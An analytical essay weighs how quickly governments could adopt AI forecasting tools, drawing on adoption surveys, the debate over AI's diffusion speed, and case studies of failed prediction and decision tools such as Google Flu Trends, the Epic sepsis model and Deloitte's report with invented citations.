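Community Notes, the correcting notes on X, are meant to earn trust without an evaluator by requiring approval from across the political spectrum instead of a simple majority. Suppose 800 left-wing and 200 right-wing readers rate two notes. The first gets approval from 90% of the left and 10% of the right, or 74% overall. The second gets approval from 65% of each side. The first note would do better in a majority vote, but the second would do better under a rule based on agreement between the two sides.

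Software can look for agreement without asking anyone how they vote. One method is to fit a formula to all the ratings:

rating = m + g + h + v × s

Here m is the average of all ratings and g is how generously this reader usually rates. The reader's viewpoint is v and the note's slant is s, and the program infers both from which readers like which notes. The remaining term, h, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and the program displays notes with a high h. The popular but one-sided note in the example would get a large s and a low h.

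This approach measures whether people find a note helpful, and people can agree on something false. It will also tend to show no note where agreement is rarest, which is often where a correction would matter most. For example, both sides might approve a note saying that a chart leaves out two years of data, but they would be unlikely to both approve one saying that a party's main policy will probably fail.

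Forethought considers it proven that bots can write notes that people find helpful, at least for some kinds of misleading post. It expects wide adoption and well-placed trust to be harder to achieve than the technology. But readers' approval doesn't show how much notes change what people believe, let alone what they do, and the essay includes no measurements of either. Forethought also proposes having AI predict which notes readers will like, so that notes can appear before anyone has voted. Readers would then be trusting a prediction of agreement instead of actual agreement, so the predictions would need regular checks against real votes.

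An AI forecaster could borrow part of this method by having people from both parties check whether its summary of the evidence is fair. They could do this even though they can't judge whether 7% is the right probability for an event in 2040. A forecast that passed this check could still be wrong, but its opponents would find it harder to dismiss as propaganda.

### Committing before seeing the answer

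Finnveden argues for agreeing on a method before it produces controversial answers, because people are confident in their own views and expect a good method to confirm them. They have no reason to oppose it until it contradicts them. This is a reason to adopt epistemic AI early, even if it isn't yet very accurate, because each controversial answer it gives could turn another group against it.

Finnveden presents this as a plausible argument and doesn't test it. Logg's experiment offers some indirect support, since the 66% who chose the model's estimate over their own did so before seeing the model's or making theirs. However, they had at most a dollar at stake, and the topic, airline passengers, wasn't political. In a 2026 experiment on health advice, reported in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than whether it came from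 a human or an AI. This also suggests that people judge an adviser partly by whether they like the answer.

In July 2026, in the same article that praised AI forecasters, Alexander asked two of them how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's program gave a probability of 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's political allies had just put much of their money and energy into getting such a treaty. Alexander described having an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was outside what these programs are probably good at.

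The reason is respectable. AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have, and the programs' record consists mostly of more ordinary questions. But Alexander gave this reason after seeing the numbers, and he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasters the first time they really challenged his worldview. He might not have looked as hard for a reason to doubt them if they had said 40%.

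This case counts against the simplest version of Finnveden's argument. Alexander already admired the method, but his general approval wasn't enough to make him accept an unwelcome answer. A commitment would have to be more specific. Before asking, a user could write down which subjects the tool's record covers and how much weight to give its answer. Someone who thought the treaty had a 20% chance and had committed to giving the AI's answer a quarter of the weight would have moved to about 15%. Someone who had ruled out questions about AI policy beforehand could justifiably have ignored the answer.

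Committing to accept a tool's answers is also risky, because the tool may be wrong. If Alexander is right about AI policy, a promise to accept every answer would have made his beliefs worse. Promising to consider a forecast and explain any disagreement in writing is therefore safer than promising to follow it.

Alexander could have accepted both numbers and still supported the treaty, because even a 1% chance can be worth pursuing if success would be valuable enough. Donors need to know how much their money would raise that chance. People might resist unwelcome forecasts less if they separated the probability of success from the decision to try.

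Cheap AI also shortens the time in which people can commit to a method before knowing its answer. A commission of human experts takes months to report, so all sides can agree to its methods first. With an AI forecaster, anyone with $8 and five minutes can see its forecast and then decide whether to support it. For existing disputes, it may be too late to agree on a method before seeing the results. But governments and opposition parties could still agree now on how they will use forecasts for decisions that nobody has framed yet, such as what to do about a dangerous model that hasn't been built. They could do so without relying on today's tools.

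### Whether good calls build a habit of reliance

Alexander is more hopeful about the long run. He thinks some very bad calls by experts in the late 2010s and early 2020s damaged trust in expertise generally. If AI makes some very good calls in the late 2020s and early 2030s, he suggests, relying on its judgement might gradually become a norm.

Alexander, however, sees clever, technically skilled people post opinions every day that an AI would quickly show to be false. Some of them are building or investing in the AI that would correct them. If people won't consult a free AI that is already on their phones, a more accurate one may not change much.

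That observation is less discouraging than it sounds. People who ask an AI and then drop a bad idea don't post about it, so public posts overrepresent people who didn't ask. People also lose little by being wrong on social media, whereas an investor who ignores a good forecaster loses money and an official who ignores one may have to explain why. Reliance will probably develop first among people who face consequences for their mistakes, as reliance on credit scores did among lenders.

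The experiments give less reason to hope that a good record will make people rely on a tool. They suggest that people notice an algorithm's mistakes more than its successes, and that a language model's good performance preserves trust more than it creates it. A few spectacular successes might still build trust, as hybrid corn's performance in the 1936 drought did, but no experiment has run for years or involved public events of that size.

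Timing is also a problem, because a norm that grows slowly out of successes in the early 2030s would be little help in a critical period that begins in 2030. Governments that want to rely on forecasts by then would have to create the habit themselves, by using forecasts in routine decisions and having rival parties check how the tool works. Public trust could follow later, if the forecasts deserve it.

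## Whether language models shorten the lead time

Governments that want officials to consult AI by 2030 may find that many already do. Half of American employees now use AI at work at least occasionally. An official who has used a chatbot daily for three years has no new interface to learn when the ministry buys an AI forecaster. AI can also write the software that connects the forecaster to the ministry's files, generate thousands of practice questions and grade the answers. Earlier technologies spread slowly largely because people had to build, install and learn to use them, and AI can now do much of that work. If this argument is right, lead time could shrink from years to months, and there would be little reason to deploy a weak tool early.

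### How fast generative AI has spread

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ran a series of nationally representative surveys asking Americans whether they used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, at home and at work. By late 2024, 45% of people aged 18 to 64 used it. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, they found that people took up generative AI at work faster than the personal computer. Its overall use outpaced both the PC and the internet by an even wider margin.

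The result for workplace adoption is sensitive to details. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that AI had spread at work only as fast as the PC. Part of AI's lead also reflects its price, since the first PCs were expensive and anyone could try ChatGPT for free. An AI forecaster is cheap too, so it should share that advantage.

Use has kept growing since then. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several such surveys, put it at 62% in May 2026.

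Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with household technologies such as electricity and the microwave. If the historical trend had continued, a product launched in 2022 would have taken about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Just under two years after ChatGPT launched, 10% of Americans were using it weekly, and 30% were about six months later. The comparison makes the older technologies look faster, because a household counts as soon as one member has the product. But it also favors ChatGPT, because opening a free website is a much smaller commitment than wiring a house for electricity.

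### Reach and depth of use

These figures measure how many people use AI at all. Other surveys cover how often people use it, whether their employers do, and what difference it makes. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports on American employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a survey of businesses, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives that survey's latest result. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations.

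| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab, May 2026 | Person uses generative AI at home or work | 62% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employee uses AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | AI has had some effect on the organisation's operating profit | 37% |
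| Gallup, August 2026 | Employee uses AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Lichtenberg, December 2026 | Business has used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employee uses AI at work every day | 16% |

The 89% and 25% figures describe very different groups of organisations. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, while the Census survey also represents corner shops. The adoption rate also depends on whether one counts businesses or workers. Suppose a town has one company with 1,000 employees that uses AI and nine shops with ten employees each that don't. Only 10% of the town's businesses use AI, but 92% of its workers work for one that does. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found a smaller gap in the Census data for last winter, when 18% of firms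 used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

Employees also use AI without their employer's involvement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% figure for firms with a survey in which 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

Small changes in a survey's wording can also greatly affect measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census survey asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any business function". According to the Federal Reserve (2026), adoption under the old question had grown by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year, which implies a rate of a little under 10%. Under the new question, the rate was about 18% by the end of December. Businesses can't have changed that much in a few weeks, so most of the jump must come from the new wording.

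By every measure, far more people use generative AI than use it heavily. About a quarter of users, or roughly 15% of the population, use it daily. Bick and colleagues estimated that in late 2024 AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all work hours and saved time equal to 1.4% of all work hours, or about 34 minutes per 40-hour week averaged over all workers. Those shares have probably risen since.

Bonney and colleagues report that 45% of firms that used AI, or about 8% of all firms, used it in strategy, second only to sales and marketing. It isn't clear what they did with it, and summarising a competitor's annual report would presumably count as strategy. But this may be the most relevant figure for epistemic AI, because it suggests that firms are willing to bring AI close to important decisions quite early.

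In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents saw some effect on profit, about the same as a year earlier, although the share whose organisations were scaling up AI rose from 38% to 44%. 80% said AI made them personally more productive. Firms may still be reorganising, as they had to before they gained from electric motors, or employees may be saving time on tasks that don't affect profit. Either way, the flat figure shows that wider use doesn't quickly change an organisation's results. It is weaker evidence about ministries, which have no profit to raise.

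### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not outdo trained teams at forecasting elections, also expect AI's larger effects to take decades. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. For an AI forecaster, they would look roughly like this:

- **Invention:** researchers develop a method, such as a language model that reasons well. Benchmarks measure progress here.
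- **Products:** a company turns the model into a program that researches a question and returns a probability. This is slow because a model that can do something isn't necessarily reliable enough to sell.
- **Early adoption:** individual analysts try the program, and learn to use it at human speed.
- **Adaptation:** a ministry changes how it prepares decisions, and laws and professional norms change too.

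Most adoption surveys cover only the third stage. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) makes the point that "deployment is not diffusion". A supplier can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

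Their best example of a consequential use comes from medicine. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. If officials behave like those doctors, they will use AI to edit memos for years before they ask it whether a policy will work.

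This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The medical figures are two years old and measure the change over a single year, when models were much worse than today's. And although users had barely changed their behaviour in a year, their use of thinking models rose dramatically once the supplier changed the default so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically. A ministry could similarly increase the use of forecasts by printing one in every briefing.

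Another part of the argument supports early deployment. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so products improve only as people use them. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. If forecasting tools work the same way, a government that waits for a better tool is relying on other users to improve it, and those users may never ask the questions governments care about.

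### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, objects to comparing AI with electricity or the PC. It compares AI instead with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. It adds that surveys of individuals probably miss the heaviest use because they leave out AI that runs inside companies' own software. Both points are fair for early adoption but less informative about adaptation, because people can start using a search engine without asking anyone to change a procedure.

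A more serious reply is that AI can now do part of the integration work. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that turning models into products still took large amounts of hand-written code. The same essay says this is out of date, since Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because AI coding tools let it build such software in-house.

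Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the guide that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so improving the system can't remove them. They find that AI often speeds up tasks that were not the bottleneck, because earlier technology had already made them fairly quick. The remaining delays come from regulation, coordination between organisations and other outside constraints. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

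A simple formula shows where the two sides disagree. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, then:

new duration / old duration = (1 − f) + f/s

Suppose a ministry takes 20 months to bring a forecaster into its decisions, and AI makes some of the work ten times faster. If that work took up 5 of the 20 months, the total falls to 15.5 months, and it would still be 15 if AI did the work instantly. If the work took up 15 months, the total falls to 6.5. The saving therefore depends largely on f, the share of the time spent on work that AI can speed up, which nobody seems to have measured for a government. It may be larger than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, because some of what looks like waiting is paperwork. An AI could draft the documents for a security review in a day, though an official would still have to read them and accept the risk.

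*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that its opponents might be completely right about diffusion, but considers this irrelevant to how much AI will eventually change the world. That is reasonable in a debate about the next fifty years. But if the opponents are right, most of the case that language models shorten the lead time fails, because slow institutions delay reliance on a tool no matter how remarkable it is.

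Still, the "decades" estimate is for whole economies, while the case for early deployment is about a few dozen institutions. Some of them could move much faster than average, as AI companies did when they handed most of their programming to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and many people expect the critical period to begin in roughly that way. So their argument is a good reason not to count on a ministry adapting in months by default, but it is only weak evidence that a determined ministry couldn't.

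### Whether AI forecasting will spread more easily than human forecasting

Human forecasting tournaments produced good methods that few governments adopted. In the 2024 Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Finnveden guessed that this is because the methods are useful, but not useful enough for an outsider who applies them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't. On this explanation, professionals can stay competitive without adopting the methods, and professions change their habits slowly.

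Finnveden expected AI to avoid both problems. AI developers already measure their systems numerically, so getting a model to give probabilities and scoring them requires no persuasion. AI's advantages over human experts should also keep growing until ignoring it puts people at a disadvantage.

The first point holds for the people who build forecasters, but less so for their intended users. A software company's comfort with probabilities doesn't make a minister's advisers comfortable with them. AI removes one source of resistance, since a government can build a scored record of AI forecasts without asking its analysts to risk their reputations. But once someone compares that record with the analysts' judgements, the analysts' errors become visible too.

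Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the second point. They don't think forecasting is like chess, where enormous computation gives machines a decisive advantage, and so far AI has only matched the best people. Finnveden's conclusion could hold even if AI never surpasses them, because AI forecasts are already far cheaper. A low price also helped credit scoring spread, but most ministers, unlike lenders, don't have large numbers of cases that each need a probability.

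*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone whose job is advising decision makers about the future, is more pessimistic. It expects accurate and abundant AI forecasts to change little by themselves, because accuracy was never the main problem. The British prime minister's office, for instance, set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. The essay collects several common explanations for this lack of interest:

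- Keeping score threatens powerful people.
- A good average record means little to someone making one high-stakes decision.
- Forecasts say what will happen, while leaders ask what they should do.
- The questions often aren't the ones that matter to the organisation.

The essay mainly argues that forecasting answers a question well once someone has chosen it, but that leaders need help working out what to ask. During the bidding war for the media company Warner, for example, people could bet on who would win, but a large shareholder such as the investment firm BlackRock cared more about how the deal would affect the share price and the rest of the industry. The essay proposes that leaders build their own model of the situation, since people act on reasoning they feel they own.

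Language models help with the last two problems on that list more than the essay's opening suggests. A ministry could give a model its draft policy, ask which uncertainties matter most, and then have it forecast those and compare the options. A tournament can't do this, because its organisers have to set the questions in advance and grade every forecaster on the same ones. The other two problems are about status and responsibility, and cheaper forecasts don't solve them. Finnveden is probably right that AI forecasting will spread more easily than human forecasting did, but human forecasting didn't spread very far. Most of the early growth will probably come from individual officials asking questions privately, not from governments changing their procedures.

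### What language models do to each part of the lead time

Language models speed up the technical parts of lead time far more than the others.

| Component | Effect of language models | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Shorter for individuals and firms, little changed for secure government systems | Contracts and security approval |
| Training | Shorter | Learning when to doubt an answer |
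| Tool building | Much shorter | Making the tool reliable |
| Data connection | Shorter | Getting permission to use the data |
| Authority | Unchanged | Deciding who must consult the tool and who answers for errors |
| Failure learning | Shorter for heavy users, longer for light users | Meeting rare failures before the model changes |
| Scoring | Less work, same wait | The predicted events |
| Trust | Sooner, but not better founded | Matching trust to accuracy |

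**Access.** Bonney and colleagues found that employees sometimes use AI in firms that haven't adopted it. But officials who handle secret files have to wait for their organisation, since a federal security authorisation reportedly still takes 210 days on average. Public forecasts may avoid part of this delay, because *The near term potential of AI forecasting* suggests that decision makers will come across them through the chatbots they already use. This would be quick, but their ministry would have no record of which forecasts they had seen.

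People can question a language model in ordinary English, so they need far less instruction than users of earlier decision aids did. Employers seem to add little guidance of their own. Only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. In organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports it are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. Encouragement may increase use, or managers may encourage AI where it is already useful.

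The clearest gain is in tool building, as the in-house software in McKinsey's survey shows. The public and social sector is behind. Fewer than a fifth of its respondents said they had built something instead of buying it, though only 71 people from that sector answered. Cost is also becoming a limit, with about 20% of all respondents saying that the expense of running AI had restricted their use of it.

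**Data connection.** An organisation that has connected one model to its systems can easily replace it with another. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid traffic from software using Anthropic's models moved to the newest model within two months. The first connection is harder because, although AI can write the code for it, a person has to decide which files the model may read.

There is no sign that language models help AI forecasters gain authority within organisations sooner. In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI. Yet when Gallup asked employees of such organisations in May, only 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done there. That is a high bar, and a forecaster could be useful without transforming anything. But requiring analysts to consult it is the kind of change that these organisations have mostly not made.

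**Failure learning.** Language models make answers easy to get, so people can practise more and learn how the tool fails, but this mostly helps heavy users. Someone who asks three questions every working day needs about ten months to reach 600 uses, enough to make it likely that they will meet a failure that occurs once in 200 uses. By then the supplier has probably replaced the model. Ten such colleagues who share what they find need only a month. But many of the employees counted in the 53% figure use AI only occasionally. For them, fluent wrong answers and frequent updates probably make this part of the lead time longer than it was with older, simpler tools.

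Finnveden proposed that AI systems write questions about the next day's news, other systems forecast the answers, and others grade the forecasts against the next day's newspaper. This makes it possible to build a large record of short-range forecasts at almost no cost. For events more than a year away, Finnveden expected developers to have no outcomes to train on. They would have to learn which kinds of reasoning predict well over a few months and hope that the same kinds work over several years.

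**Trust.** Half of McKinsey's respondents who use AI at work said it helps them make better decisions. Almost none of them can have checked this against a scored record, so this is their impression, though it may well be correct. An office that starts using an AI forecaster today may so have to spend some of its lead time teaching staff to rely on it less.

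## What happens when a tool is deployed too early

Staff who rely on an AI forecaster more than its accuracy justifies will eventually pass one of its mistakes to someone important. Suppose a ministry acts on a bad forecast and wastes £2 million. The minister might then ban all AI forecasters, including better ones from other suppliers. The official who funded the trial could move the budget elsewhere, and the procurement office could write rules that add a year to the next attempt. These consequences may cost far more than £2 million, and they are the main reason to hold back a tool that isn't ready. Judging by five well-known failures, such consequences are real but usually smaller than one might fear.

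### Losing trust and regaining it

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. About a hundred students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes and rated how much each would change their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news, such as falsified records, had a much larger effect than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The only item that raised trust a great deal was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal power to shut the plant down.

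The good and bad items weren't equally surprising, though. People expect a nuclear plant to get through the year safely, so they learn little when it does. Suppose a sound tool fails on a fraction s of its uses and an unsound one fails on a larger fraction u. For someone who reasons correctly from the evidence, the number of successes needed to cancel out one failure is:

n = ln(u/s) / ln((1 − s)/(1 − u))

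If sound tools fail 1% of the time and unsound ones 10%, it takes about 24 successes to offset one failure, but if the rates are 30% and 40%, it takes about 2. Trust is therefore most fragile when people expect near-perfection, and a supplier who says in advance that a forecaster will often look wrong stands to lose less trust from an early miss.

Later surveys support Slovic's asymmetry but also show its limits. Poortinga and Pidgeon's *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004) found the asymmetry again in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. In two surveys about nuclear power and food, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's reactions to news depended both on whether it was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. Existing trust can survive some bad news, which helps an established tool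 more than a new one.

Trust can also come back. In a 2006 experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, people repeatedly chose whether to hand money to a partner who might keep it all. Several rounds of good behaviour restored trust after a partner had behaved badly, but if the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology. This fits Eiser and White's view, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (2005), that people trust those who seem honest as well as knowledgeable. If a supplier hides a tool's mistake, hiding it may therefore do more lasting damage than the mistake itself.

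### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing a prediction market where traders would bet on political and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. The designers promised forecasts that combined knowledge scattered among many people. On July 28, two senators accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorism. Sample screens on the project's website had mentioned an assassination and a missile attack. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and the head of the DARPA office behind it soon left.

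The market had made no bad forecasts, because nobody had yet traded on it. In *The Policy Analysis Market* (2007), Robin Hanson, an economist who had helped design the market, calls it a thwarted experiment.

The US intelligence agencies didn't open their own market until seven years later. It was classified and involved no money, so a similar scandal was much less likely. The 2003 cancellation may have caused much of the delay, but the agencies might have been slow anyway. Commercial prediction markets have since grown large enough to provoke a new dispute. In its introduction to a recent interview with Hanson, the Cato Institute, an American think tank, described a policy backlash and lawmakers' anger about insider trading.

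### Google Flu Trends

For almost seven years from 2008, Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks, and Google promised nearly the same information within a day. In early tests, its estimates had a 0.97 correlation with the official figures.

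To build the model, Google's engineers had searched 50 million search terms for those that best fit 1,152 data points. With that many candidates, some will fit by luck. The engineers had to throw out terms about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season.

The model then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which started outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but from August 2011 the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that even three-week-old official data gave a better estimate of current flu than Google did. The table shows the average errors over the paper's test period.

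| Method | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.49 |
| Older official data | 0.31 |
| Both combined | 0.23 |

The tool was still useful as one input among several, and regular recalibration would have corrected much of its error. Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine had partly caused the error. For instance, Google had begun to suggest extra search terms, which could make people search for flu treatments more often even if no more of them were ill.

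Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. Some people had evidently begun to doubt the whole approach, because Lazer and colleagues pointed out in a short follow-up, *Twitter* (2014), that other big data projects didn't all have the same problems. But official interest in flu forecasting grew. The CDC launched a forecasting contest in late 2013, the same year as the embarrassing headlines, and has continued to work with outside forecasters.

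### Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon promised the system would help doctors choose cancer treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project, according to a university audit, and shelved it without using it to treat patients.

IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. It was trained largely on invented cases and the preferences of that hospital's doctors. At a hospital in India, its advice on breast cancer matched the local experts' in 93% of cases. A South Korean hospital found 49% agreement on colon cancer, and a Danish hospital found about 33% and decided not to use the system. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since the local doctors could have been wrong. But a hospital that had seen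 only the Indian result would have expected much more agreement than the South Korean and Danish hospitals found.

In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. There was no public evidence that they had harmed a patient. IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health business. Watson's reputation never recovered, but most American doctors still came to use AI for less ambitious tasks.

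### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors catch it early. In 2018 the hospital software company Epic released a model that warns staff which patients are at risk. Epic had built and tested it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

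Researchers usually judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found 0.63. At a typical setting, the model raised an alert for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

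Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms, which is true, but it would also miss more cases. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model's accuracy also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so the model was as accurate as Epic had said in some places and worse than guessing in others.

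Epic released a second version in 2022, a year after the bad result, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. The first large independent test across several health systems came later. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within 12 hours.

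Hospitals therefore quickly trusted Epic again, and this time they were mostly right to. But many did so before they had much independent evidence, just as they had done with the first version.

### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system used to penalize welfare claimants. Deloitte's report cost about A$440,000 and appeared in mid-2025. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed references to papers that didn't exist and alerted the media.

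According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had never written. It also cited a real article by another scholar, Terry Carney, under a false title, to support a point about software design that had little to do with the article's argument. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used it to summarise a court case and format citations without telling the department. Deloitte later acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors.

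The department published a corrected version of Deloitte's report on its website six weeks after a journalist first asked about the errors. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the new version left out more than a dozen false references and footnotes, along with an invented quotation from a judge. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the price, partly because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

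The damage to Deloitte's reputation spread beyond one report. In November, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described similar allegations about a health report for a Canadian province. In December, Australia's finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers, according to *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

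At first sight, the effect on Deloitte's government work looks severe. Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) counts the consultancy contracts that the Australian government awarded to each large firm:

| Firm | July 2024 to June 2025 | July to December 2025 | Change in annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 94 | 26 | −45% |
| EY | 91 | 24 | −47% |
| KPMG | 125 | 67 | +7% |

EY had nothing to do with the report, yet its contracts fell by about as much as Deloitte's. Deloitte's decline may therefore have had other causes, such as the government's policy of using fewer consultants. The second period also includes several weeks before the errors became public.

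Another supplier's case gives a rough idea of how long a government can take to reinstate a supplier. In August 2024 the Department of Finance suspended McNair, a market research firm, over an employee's misconduct. The department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) reports that the firm dismissed the employee, commissioned an independent investigation and tightened its data checks, and that its managing director resigned. The department lifted the suspension after about a year.

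### How far the blame spread

In most of these cases, the product or its supplier suffered much more than the class of tools it belonged to. Flu forecasting and medical AI kept growing, and Epic sold hospitals a successor to the model that had failed. The Policy Analysis Market is the main exception. It was also the only one of the five that people attacked on moral grounds, and better accuracy would not have answered that objection.

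This is encouraging for epistemic AI, but five famous cases aren't conclusive. Nobody records when a cautious official decides not to buy a tool after reading about Watson. The other four failures also happened in fields with many buyers, where one buyer's disappointment doesn't stop another from trying something else. A government may have only one office that could use an AI forecaster for decisions about AI, and a single bad experience there could matter a great deal.

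Australia did tighten its rules on contractors' use of AI. Updated contract templates from the Department of Finance let government bodies forbid suppliers from using AI. If they allow it, the supplier may use only approved systems, and must check the output and keep detailed records. The government also planned clauses making contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The notice about the templates doesn't mention Deloitte, so the scandal may not have caused the change. But the rules directly address what Deloitte got wrong, and they would slow a careful supplier by days or weeks.

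Meanwhile, the government continued to adopt AI. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a mid-year briefing, says that most central government bodies had to appoint a chief AI officer by June 30. It also mentions new agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft.

### When a weak tool keeps its users' trust

The opposite danger is trust lock-in, and Forethought describes two ways it could happen. A mediocre tool might become popular before better ones exist, and its owner would then have a commercial reason to make it praise itself and disparage its rivals. Or someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks neutral but steers its users.

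A slanted tool could be hard to catch. If a fact-checker is accurate on 95% of claims and misleading on the 5% that affect its owner's business, a user who carefully checks 20 randomly chosen answers has a 36% chance of seeing no misleading ones. Someone who did find one might reasonably take it for an ordinary mistake.

The Epic model shows that a weak tool can stay in use for years. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan result and three years after its replacement came out. Their continued use doesn't necessarily reflect misplaced trust, because some may have had good local results or not got round to switching. But the new version did better at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, so patients at organisations still using the old one may be getting worse warnings than they could.

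Forethought says it isn't clear that developing a tool earlier makes bad lock-in more likely, because some tool will have the first-mover advantage whenever it appears. If developers who worry about lock-in wait until their tools are good, they leave that advantage to people who aren't worried about it.

This reply depends on how likely someone else is to launch first. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a careless first tool is worth 2, a careful but early one 6, and a careful one launched later 10. If a careless rival launches in the meantime with probability a, waiting is worth 2a + 10(1 − a) on average, so launching early is better only if a is above 50%.

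For AI forecasters sold to the public, *a* is surely close to 100%, since several companies already offer them. The reply is strong there if the careful developer has a real chance of winning users and stays careful under competition. It is much weaker for a tool that advises a single ministry, because the ministry can decide not to adopt any such tool this year.

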